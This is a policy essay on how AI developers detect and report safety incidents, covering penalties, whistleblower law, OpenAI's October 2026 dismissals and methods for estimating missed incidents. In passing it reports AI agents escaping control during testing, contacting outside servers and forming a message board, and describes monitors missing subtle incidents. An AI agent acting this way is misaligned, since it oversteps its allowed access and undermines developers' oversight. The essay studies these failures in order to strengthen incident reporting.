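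In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's proceedings and of misprision of felony, which means knowing of a felony and taking steps to conceal it. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Neither offence covers silence alone. A supervisor who leaves an engineer's message in his inbox for three days has done nothing comparable, and threatening supervisors with prison for such delays would mostly give them a reason to avoid hearing about incidents. Criminal law is better suited to the few people who deceive investigators.

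Prosecutors treated Uber much more leniently than they treated Sullivan. In July 2022 they agreed not to charge the company, partly because its new managers had investigated the breach and disclosed it. They never charged Travis Kalanick, who was chief executive in 2016 and had known of the breach. The judge questioned this when sentencing Sullivan. The head of a central body might reasonably worry about taking the blame alone. A written record of who made each decision would protect her, and so would the power to notify a regulator without anyone's approval.

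### When fines discourage looking

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, set out the main objection to heavy corporate fines in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Closer monitoring of staff deters some wrongdoing, because staff know they are more likely to be caught. But it also uncovers wrongdoing that the authorities would otherwise have missed, and the company then has to pay for it. If the second effect outweighs the first, the company saves money by monitoring less.

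Suppose that a developer with poor monitoring has 20 incidents a year, and that the state learns of a tenth of them from outsiders. Better monitoring makes teams more careful and cuts the number to 12. The company finds six of these, and the state learns of all six because staff talk and investigators can demand records. The state learns of a tenth of the other six, as before. The full fine is $1 million per incident. (All of these figures are invented.)

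| | Poor monitoring | Good monitoring, full fines | Good monitoring, 90% discount for reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Average number of full fines | 2 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| Discounted fines | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | $2 million | $6.6 million | $1.2 million |

With full fines, the safer company pays over three times as much as the careless one. Raising the fine to $10 million would widen the gap from $4.6 million to $46 million. With the discount, good monitoring saves the company $800,000, and a higher fine increases the saving. The discount has to exceed about 77% before good monitoring lowers the company's total fines, and must be larger still to cover the cost of monitoring.

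Reporting an incident must also be cheaper than hiding it. If the company thought the state had a one-in-twenty chance of discovering a concealed incident, it would expect concealment to cost $50,000 on average, compared with $100,000 for reporting. The fine for concealment would have to exceed $2 million to make reporting cheaper. Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed a combination of this kind in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), with lower penalties for companies that monitor themselves, report what they find and cooperate.

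The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered similar terms since 1995. It waives the whole punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, or 75% of that part if the company finds it another way. The company must disclose the violation within 21 days and before a regulator or outsider would have found it, and must usually give up any money it saved by breaking the rule. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that companies were more likely to report themselves after recent inspections or other enforcement, so the discount seems to work best when companies also face a credible threat of enforcement.

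On these terms, OpenAI would have earned no discount for either of its best-known incidents. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself but took at least 29 days to notify Australia.

One objection to discounting penalties for companies that report incidents is that they will test carelessly and rely on reporting to reduce the penalty. A state can limit this by refusing discounts for repeated incidents of the same kind. The discount also shouldn't reduce what the company owes its victims.

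SB 53 partly avoids Arlen's problem because it fines a developer for failing to report an incident, not for having one. But a developer that doesn't discover an incident has nothing to report, and anything it does discover can help the state sue it under other laws.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, illustrates this risk. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring. He relies partly on OpenAI's own admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Lawyers for another developer could easily conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

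Bonta would presumably reply that he is suing over unsafe tests and misleading statements, and that OpenAI has been far from open. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with mostly public information and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and would keep working with the attorney general.

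The civil penalties may matter less to OpenAI than the other remedies California is seeking. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though a court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change how it operates.

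### What Denmark changed

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported that two aircraft had come too close risked punishment for their own mistakes, and journalists could obtain the reports. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association explained on national television why so many controllers did not report incidents. Parliament changed the law the following year.

The law made reporting compulsory and failure to report punishable. In return, it made reports confidential and protected controllers from prosecution and discipline over what they reported, provided they did so within 72 hours. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage or mistakes caused by alcohol or drugs. Anyone who breaches the confidentiality of a report can also be punished.

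Reports to Naviair, which runs air traffic control in Denmark, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003).

Protection from punishment probably explains much of the rise in reports, but other things changed at the same time. Failing to report became an offence, reports became confidential, and Naviair put more effort into analysing them and telling controllers what it had learned. The older figure may also cover a narrower class of events. The additional reports gave Naviair far more to learn from, but they do not by themselves show that flying became safer.

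Supporters and opponents of punishing individuals can both cite Denmark's reform. Supporters argue that shareholders pay the company's fines, while a supervisor with a bonus tied to a release date may lose nothing by holding back a report. Opponents argue that fear keeps people quiet, especially since the first person to notice an incident may well have helped cause it. Denmark dealt with both problems by punishing people who failed to report and protecting those who did from the consequences of what they reported.

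An AI developer could do the same. If the engineer in the invented case had misconfigured the firewall herself, she should be able to report the stray connection without the report counting against her. The company could still retrain her or take away her access to the firewall. It could punish her if she had sabotaged the system, or if it learned that she had known of the incident and chosen not to report it.

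A late report should still earn protection if it arrives before the company learns of the incident some other way. Otherwise, an engineer who misses the one-hour limit has a reason never to report. Denmark's strict 72-hour cut-off carries more of this risk, though it may have encouraged controllers to report promptly.

Supervisors should face stricter discipline than engineers for the same delay. An engineer has to recognise an incident, which is difficult, while a supervisor who receives a report only has to forward it, and timestamps make any delay easy to prove. Proving that an engineer deliberately kept quiet is much harder, so the credibility of penalties for silence will depend on the company's audits. The harshest penalties should be for anyone, including an executive, who alters a log or presses a colleague to withdraw a report.

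### California's anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal process through which employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report anonymously. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53.

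Every month, the developer must update the person who made the report on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer must leave that person out.

The quarterly update is a useful second route to the board. It would make it harder for executives to keep a warning about weak monitoring from the board, provided that someone submitted the warning through the channel. But a live incident still needs the faster chain, because a lot can happen in AI development within a quarter. The agents' message board appeared, disappeared and reappeared in well under two months.

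Ganz and Koch recommend that the channel be independent of both executives and the legal team, ideally under the board's control. They argue that without mandatory timelines, people tend to believe that nobody will act, and they call this belief the main deterrent to whistleblowing. The EU's whistleblowing directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. California's monthly updates are much more frequent, but they could become a formality if developers wrote only that the matter was "under review".

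Anonymity will often do little to hide who made a report. If only three people read the log of an overnight run, a report about one line in it probably came from one of them. The central body may also need to ask follow-up questions, such as which server the agent reached, so the system should let it exchange messages with anonymous reporters. Confidential reporting, in which the central body knows the reporter's name but tells nobody else, will usually work better for ordinary incidents.

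### Duty speech

Lawyers use the term "duty speech" for statements an employee makes as part of her job. The law protects these statements less, which is a problem for a mandatory reporting rule because such a rule makes reporting part of everyone's job.

In the best-known American case, *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for statements they make as part of their official duties. Private employees rely on other laws, but courts have sometimes applied similar reasoning to them. In *Kidwell v. Sybaritic* (2010), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled against a company lawyer who had lost his job after emailing managers about conduct he considered illegal. The lead opinion reasoned that he had sent the email to do his job, not to expose an illegality. Minnesota's legislature amended the state's whistleblower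 law three years later.

California's general whistleblower law is more generous. It protects employees who report suspected legal violations to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate, whether or not reporting is part of their job. But the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation. SB 53's own protection against retaliation also requires the employee to believe that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act.

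An engineer who has seen one odd line in a log may believe none of these things. She might qualify under the general law if the agent seemed to have broken into somebody's server, since computer intrusion is a crime. But the company's lawyer could argue that a software error is not a violation. Reporters are less likely to have legal protection the earlier a company wants to hear about an incident.

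Ganz and Koch propose that legislators explicitly protect duty speech on the same terms as any other disclosure. They also favour California's existing presumption that an employer who punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure has retaliated. Their other proposals include criminal penalties for managers who retaliate, and temporary permission to stay in the US for foreign employees who would otherwise lose their visas.

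Employers can fairly object that a safety researcher who reports every week would always be within 90 days of a disclosure, so dismissing her for poor work could become difficult. In the earlier example with 1,017 reports a year, about 250 people would be within the window at any time if each report came from a different person. But the employer has to rebut the presumption only if it punishes one of them, and it can do so with evidence, which a company that documents poor performance should have.

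Without waiting for legislation, a developer can add a paragraph to its reporting rule promising that nobody will suffer for a good-faith report, even if the report is mistaken, concerns the reporter's own error or is part of her normal work. It should put the same promise in employment contracts, where a court is more likely to enforce it than in a handbook.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

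Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. In September OpenAI was investigating who had told a news site about the design of its Astra model. Its security staff suspected the three researchers of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom METR had hired to help read the Hugging Face logs. The staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging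 app Signal to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company's public statement of 9 October cited a "breach of trust" but gave no specific reasons, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

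The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared, which urged developers to keep their models' reasoning visible. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

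Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. If her account is complete, she reported her own error and lost her job over it, an outcome the Danish law was meant to prevent.

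Critics see the dismissals as a warning to others. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an article with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of Congress have asked OpenAI what the three shared, with whom, and whether it has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also want Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

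Any developer would struggle to keep such a broad promise, because some safety information is also commercially valuable or useful to attackers. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic tells staff to share information, except for some categories, including model architectures. OpenAI also has a reasonable objection to disappearing messages, since investigators may later need them, although Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

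The law probably gives the researchers little protection for what they told outsiders. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explained that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him as saying that disclosures to outside safety organisations probably shouldn't have such protection. Bullock reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were right. The law is more favourable to the concerns the researchers raised inside OpenAI, but they would have to show that those concerns met the legal tests and contributed to their dismissal.

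Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled. The researchers' former colleagues may not know either. They saw METR's main contact lose his job five weeks after METR published its report, and Korbak says that some are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible whatever OpenAI's reasons were, because staff who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can't be sure they are following it themselves.

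A developer can reduce this fear without giving up its right to dismiss people who leak. It should write down what staff may tell evaluators and through which channels. The board's safety committee should review the evidence before the developer dismisses anyone who has reported an incident or worked with evaluators in the previous 90 days. The developer should then give the employee written reasons that name the rule and the conduct. If OpenAI's evidence is as strong as the company says, such a review would have taken a few days and given its remaining staff a better reason to believe the company.

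## Checking how many incidents the chain catches

Penalties for silence work only if the company can sometimes discover it. The number of reports does not show how many incidents staff keep quiet about, because it depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them staff report. If reports rise from 40 a year to 60, incidents may have risen from 100 to 150 with staff still reporting 40% of them, or incidents may have stayed at 100 while the share reported rose from 40% to 60%. A fall in reports could likewise mean fewer incidents or a smaller share reported.

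Occasionally, reports rise so sharply that the increase must come mainly from people reporting a larger share of incidents, as when Danish air traffic controllers' reports went from about 15 to more than 900 in a year. Most changes are much smaller, so a company needs another way to estimate how many incidents there were. It can reread its records, plant test incidents, or compare two overlapping sources.

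### Rereading the records

In a record review, somebody from outside the team takes a sample of runs, reads the logs in full and lists every event that staff should have reported. She checks the list against the central body's files only after finishing it, because starting with the files would tend to make her look for more incidents of the same kind. The share of her list that appears in the files is an estimate of the chain's capture rate.

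Incidents are rare, so a random sample of runs will contain few of them. Suppose a developer has 100,000 agent runs a year, and 100 of them contain an incident. A random sample of 1,000 runs would contain one incident on average. If 80 of the incidents happen in the 5,000 runs that have internet access, a random sample of 1,000 runs from that group would contain about 16. The reviewer should still read some runs without internet access, because nobody expects incidents there. When she combines the two samples, she has to weight each group's results by its share of all runs.

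Software can do an initial check for missed incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes monitors that periodically review aggregated logs and can find failures that real-time classifiers miss. But a second monitor that reads the same log as the first can't find an event missing from that log.

Finding no mistakes in a small sample is also weak evidence that mistakes are rare. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched companies' securities filings for mentions of AI incidents and found none for 300 incidents. To check their searches, they read the filings for 40 of those incidents in full and found no missed mentions. They calculated that the true miss rate could still be as high as 7.2%, since a rate that high would produce no misses in 40 cases one time in twenty. At that rate, the searches would have missed mentions of about 22 of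 the 300 incidents, three times as many as the seven they had found. A developer that rereads 40 closed cases and finds no mistakes can't rule out a similar error rate in the rest.

### What hospitals miss

The best evidence from record reviews comes from American hospitals. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified cases of harm among a nationally representative sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, then asked the hospitals for their incident reports. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) estimates that the hospitals' reporting systems captured 14% of these cases. Every hospital reviewed had such a system, and administrators said they relied heavily on it.

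Fear of punishment may not have been the main reason staff did not report events. For 61% of all the harm events, administrators said that staff had not seen the event as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. These explanations come from administrators, who may prefer to say that a nurse misunderstood the rules than that she was afraid. Severity did not seem to make reporting much more likely. HealthExec's *OIG* notes that staff had reported only two of the 18 most serious events, which ended in death or permanent disability.

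The inspector general recommended that federal agencies give hospitals a list of potentially reportable events. The invented example's list of triggers for AI staff has the same purpose, since an engineer who mistakes a stray connection for a bug is in much the same position as these nurses and doctors.

A follow-up in July 2025 found the same confusion. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the inspectors found 299 harm events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018, and that 154 hospitals returned surveys about 266 of them. Hospitals had not captured 49% of the events, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* says that hospitals often applied narrow definitions of harm and investigated few of the events they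 did capture.

This figure is much higher than 14%, but the later study also counted events that hospitals caught through other surveillance systems. OR Manager (2025) reports that hospitals most often detected events through manual review of medical records, so staff may have become only slightly more willing to report.

OR Manager also lists some of the reasons hospitals gave for missing events. In 20% of the answers, the reason was that nobody could distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying illness. In 16%, it was the lack of a reporting protocol, and in another 8%, it was a belief that the hospital's systems should have flagged the event. An AI developer that adds automated monitoring should expect some of its engineers to think the same about its systems.

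The inspectors also followed the events to the next link, from the hospital to the government. In the earlier round, about 12% of harm events met a state's requirements for reporting, but hospitals reported only 1% of events. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* found that the hospitals' internal systems had not identified most of the events that went unreported despite meeting these requirements, so the states' laws could have little effect. In the later round, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* looked only at the 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, and they reported five. The sample is small, but it suggests that the last link often fails too.

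The percentages will not apply to AI developers. Hospital patients are already ill, which makes harm hard to recognise, and routine harm is far more common in hospitals than escaped agents are at a developer. Developers' logs are also more complete than most medical records. The reasons staff don't report incidents seem more likely to apply, because they depend on whether staff know what counts as an incident.

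### Planted incidents

A planted incident is a harmless fake that tests whether the chain works. For example, a tester could add a line to the log of an overnight run showing an agent connecting to an outside server, which the company secretly owns. Similarly, airport software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

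Timing real incidents leaves out any that nobody reports. Planting fake ones avoids this problem, because the tester knows when each one began and can see where in the chain it stopped, even if no report arrives. If staff report 21 of 30 planted incidents and the central body handles 18 of those correctly, the chain's success rate is 60%, and 9 of the 12 failures are incidents that staff didn't report. With only 30 tests, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%.

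The tests probably overestimate how many real incidents the chain catches. Staff who know about them may read logs more carefully, and the tester can plant only the kinds of incident she has thought of. Planted incidents also embarrass nobody, so the tests would mostly measure how often harmless reports arrive. In the earlier example of a three-link chain, 97% of harmless reports arrived but only 16% of embarrassing ones. A tester could make some fakes more embarrassing, for instance by making it appear that the team had ignored its own plan for the run.

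Somebody might also dismiss a real incident as a test, or the central body might notify California of a fake one. One person outside the chain should hold a list of every planted incident and be reachable at any hour. Staff should treat each incident as real until that person confirms otherwise, and the central body should check with that person just before it sends a notice. If nobody answers, it should send the notice anyway, since withdrawing a mistaken notice is easier than explaining a late one.

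### Comparing two sources

A company can also estimate how many incidents it has missed from the overlap between two lists. Suppose that in one year staff report 40 incidents, automated logs catch 30, and 12 appear in both. Staff therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents in the logs, or 40%. If they were equally likely to report the incidents that the logs missed, then their 40 reports are 40% of all incidents, and the total is:

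40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so the company found 58% of the total and missed about 42. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and count how many marked fish are in the next catch.

With an overlap of only 12, chance can shift the estimate a lot. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 incidents to about 129. Matching errors can also shift it. If a clerk missed three of the 12 matches between reports, the overlap would fall to nine and the estimate would rise to 133.

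A more serious problem is that the two sources may not be independent. The table shows two invented cases in which the formula gives the wrong answer.

| | Staff | Logs | Both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sources are independent | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Both sources mostly catch conspicuous incidents | 40 | 30 | 13 | 92 | 150 |
| Staff don't report what the monitor has flagged | 34 | 30 | 6 | 170 | 100 |

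In the second row, 50 of the 150 incidents are conspicuous. Staff report 60% of these and the logs catch 40%, while each source catches only 10% of the 100 quiet ones. The lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low. The company would think it had found 62% of its incidents when it had found 38%. It couldn't detect the error from its figures, because they would look almost identical to those in the first row.

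In the third row, engineers see that the monitor has raised an alert and don't report half of those incidents themselves. This shrinks the overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

The error in the second row is probably more common, because people notice an agent that crashes a server but not one that quietly copies a file. The formula also leaves out incidents that neither source could ever detect, which are an extreme version of the same problem. A developer should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

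A large overlap can also mislead. According to LLMBase, OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported, but employees may have reported only behaviour so odd that any monitor would have flagged it. The formula would still give a total equal to the number of incidents the monitor flagged, which would wrongly imply that it missed none if there were subtler incidents that it didn't flag.

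The central body can calculate the estimate twice, with and without reports from staff who had already seen an alert or another report, if its records identify them. A third source, such as incidents reported by outsiders, also helps. If staff reported 40% of the incidents in the logs but only 10% of those reported by outsiders, the staff reports and the logs probably cover the same easy cases.

### What changed when reporting became a duty

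Studies of child protection offer the best evidence on what happens when the law requires individuals to report. Western Australia introduced a law requiring professionals such as police, teachers, doctors and nurses to report suspected child sexual abuse. Mathews and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification*, compared the three years before the law with the four years after it.

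| Yearly average | 2006–08 | 2009–12 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by the groups that the law covers | 662 | 2,448 | 3.7 times |
| Investigations | 451 | 1,363 | 3.0 times |
| Cases that investigators substantiated | 160 | 327 | 2.0 times |

The share of reports that led to a substantiated case fell from 24% to 13%, so the average report became less informative. But the state identified about twice as many abused children, with roughly 11 extra reports for each extra case. In the invented comparison of reporting thresholds, a developer accepted 128 false alarms for each extra incident it caught.

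The increase strained the agency at first. The share of reports it investigated fell significantly in the first two years and later recovered to its old level. If an AI developer's employees already send 300 voluntary reports a year, an increase of the same size would bring roughly 1,100. That figure is useful for planning but isn't a forecast, because a company's rule lacks the force of a state law and covers a different subject.

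A before-and-after study can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes in those years. *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse* (2020) examined Western Australia alongside Victoria, which had imposed reporting duties more than a decade earlier. It attributed increases in reports of sexual abuse both to the new duty and to greater public awareness after major events. A developer that introduced a reporting rule just after the Hugging Face attack would also struggle to tell whether the rule or the attack had led its staff to speak up.

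A doubling in known cases also gives little indication of how many remain hidden. The same study cites research in which surveys asking people about their own childhoods found rates of abuse thirty times higher than studies relying on informants. A developer could cheaply do the same by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they had seen an incident in the past year that they did not report.

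A Canadian study came closer to measuring a capture rate. In *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?*, Tonmyr, Mathews and colleagues (2018) looked at whether people who said they had been maltreated as children had been in contact with child protection services. They compared the answers with the dates of each province's mandatory reporting laws. Contact rose as provinces introduced the laws, particularly for severe and frequent maltreatment. Because the study began with people who reported maltreatment, an increase in maltreatment alone could not explain the rise. But the study relies on people's memories, and other changes in the same decades could have contributed. Tonmyr and colleagues say nobody has yet established whether the laws improved children's lives.

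### Binding everyone

Some American states go further and require every adult to report suspected abuse. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared 15 jurisdictions that did this with 30 that required only certain professionals to report. It used records of 204,414 children reported as suspected victims of physical abuse in 2013.

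The two groups of states did not differ significantly in their rates of reports or of confirmed cases. In states where the law required everyone to report, non-professionals such as relatives and neighbours made 20% of the reports, compared with 14% in the other states. Reports in the states with universal duties were also less likely to be confirmed, and the gap was almost twice as large for reports from non-professionals as for those from professionals. Ho and colleagues concluded that universal duties may not be the way to protect more children from physical abuse.

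This is weaker evidence against universal duties than it first appears. The study compares different states at one point in time, so it can't show what would have happened in the same state without the law. Report rates also ranged from about one per 10,000 children in Missouri to 160 in Vermont, so a comparison of 45 jurisdictions could easily miss a moderate effect. The data leave out reports that agencies did not follow up, so a universal duty may have produced many more reports than the study shows. The study also covers only physical abuse, and earlier research had linked universal duties to more confirmed cases of neglect.

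Most of an AI developer's staff are more like the teachers and doctors than the neighbours, because they work with the models and the company can train them. The study gives some reason to doubt that requiring the sales team to report will uncover many incidents. Requiring everyone to report is still sensible, since a rule with no exemptions is simpler and a salesperson may hear about an incident from a customer. The developer should spend most of its training budget on people who read logs.

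### AI incidents in securities filings

Research on AI companies has instead measured how often incidents that are already public appear in reports to investors. Chincholikar and Chawla began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the US, and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

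Only seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%, were identifiable in company filings. In four cases the filing described the incident itself, and in three it mentioned only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit. For another 278, the company discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms without mentioning the incident. The companies that disclosed incidents tended to have suffered large losses or faced formal legal action. General Motors, for example, reported costs of about $478 million connected with Cruise, its self-driving car business.

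*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a larger sample. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of 1,901 incidents, and half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company's filings did not mention either before or after the incident. The two studies are only partly independent, because both draw on the AI Incident Database.

The 2% figure is the share of incidents these companies disclosed, and their internal chains may have caught more. Under securities law, disclosure depends on whether a reasonable investor would think the information important, so the companies could have known about all 307 incidents and properly disclosed seven. Chincholikar and Chawla say they are not accusing anyone of breaking the law. The sample also contains only incidents that journalists had heard about, whereas an internal chain matters most for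 those that nobody outside has noticed. And it excludes private companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic both were when the researchers copied the database in July 2026.

The best-known figures about developers' own monitoring don't measure capture rates either. OpenAI admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times, but that figure counts only known incidents, with no estimate of how many went unnoticed. The finding that people, not monitors, reported many of the incidents in AI cloud services also covers only known incidents. METR's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring were closer to a test with planted incidents, but they tested the monitors more than the people who are supposed to act on the alerts.

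For a published figure to be useful, the developer would need to explain how it found its sample of incidents and report how many were already in the central body's files, and how many of those arrived in time to meet a legal deadline. OpenAI could calculate such a figure from its search of old test records by checking whether staff reported each incident it finds at the time.

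## Counting the costs

Most of the running cost of a reporting chain is people's time, and the central body is likely to spend more of it than the engineers who write the reports. Suppose that a developer has 4,000 staff, who each file two reports a year. Each report arrives 1.5 times on average, because of second witnesses and second routes, and each arrival takes two hours of somebody's time in all. The yearly total is:

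4,000 × 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 24,000 hours

At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 13 full-time posts, or a third of 1% of the company's working time. At $200 an hour, it costs $4.8 million. The two hours might divide as follows. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Who spends the time | Minutes per arrival | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| The person who reports | 20 | 4,000 |
| Supervisors, who comment and forward | 10 | 2,000 |
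| The central body | 70 | 14,000 |
| Lawyers | 20 | 4,000 |

The formula omits the fixed cost of keeping one duty officer available day and night. That cover takes 8,760 hours a year, or almost five posts, however few reports arrive. In this example the central body has enough work to fill those hours. A smaller developer would be paying mostly for idle time, so it has a stronger reason to let its security team take reports overnight.

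### Which assumption matters most

Doubling any number in the formula doubles the total, so the least certain numbers matter most. A company knows how many staff it has, so the table varies only the other three numbers, one at a time.

| Assumption | Budget | Low value | Posts | High value | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per person per year | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 27 |
| Arrivals per report | 1.5 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
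| Hours per arrival | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 53 |

The time spent on each incoming report could raise the cost the most, and it depends mainly on what share of reports the central body investigates. An average of two hours could mean that 90% of reports take one hour and the 10% that are investigated take 11. If the central body investigated 30% instead, the average would rise to four hours and the company would need 27 posts, even if staff reported the same incidents.

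The number of reports per person is also very uncertain. The earlier example of a low reporting threshold produced 1,017 reports a year, or about one for every four people here. At that rate, the whole chain would need fewer than two posts. But the company will learn its actual rate within a few months, and can then control the total by deciding which reports deserve a full investigation.

### Records that other people may read

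A written report can end up in court or in a newspaper. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, relies partly on the company's own count of its incidents. This risk is hard to budget for, but if keeping good records raised a developer's chance of losing a $100 million case by one percentage point a year, the expected cost would be $1 million a year, about a fifth of the cost of staff time.

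Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* gives lawyers' standard advice, which is to involve lawyers in assessing an incident so that the assessment is part of a privileged investigation. Privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from a court, but it doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a court could still order the company to hand over the agent's log. Sending every report through a lawyer would therefore add delay and protect little. A company without records would also struggle to prove that it had acted promptly.

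Companies may also hide problems because they fear the consequences of reporting them. In Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, calls this the worst scenario. Safe harbours reduce that fear but can't remove it.

### What the US government expects cyber reporting to cost

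The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, comes with a detailed official estimate for a comparable duty. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and healthcare to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, published its proposed rule in April 2024. It expected about 210,000 reports by 2033, but said the number could be anywhere from 84,000 to 464,000. Its main estimate of the cost from 2023 to 2033 comes to $2.6 billion:

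| Cost | $ million |
|---|---|
| Companies read the rule and work out whether it applies | 1,056 |
| Companies keep data and records | 306 |
| Companies fill in reports | 79 |
| Companies call the help desk and respond to enforcement | 4 |
| The government runs the system | 1,175 |

Filling in reports would make up only 3% of the total cost of the CIRCIA rule. Companies would spend over five times as much, $432 million, finding out that the rule doesn't apply to them, because CISA assumes that almost 13 million businesses would check. AI reporting laws cover a handful of developers, so this expense would be tiny, and the CIRCIA total is a poor guide to what those laws would cost.

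The time per report is more useful. CISA estimates that a first report takes three hours and an update seven and a half. If a developer had 20 reportable incidents a year and had to send a report and an update on each to four authorities, one of them European, the filings would take 840 hours at CISA's rates, or about half a full-time post. If the European filings took ten times as long because they need a root-cause analysis, the total would be 2,730 hours, or one and a half posts. Arnold and Llerena call the state AI laws' reporting requirement "low-cost" without giving a figure, and this rough calculation supports them, though the internal chain that produces the notices costs far more.

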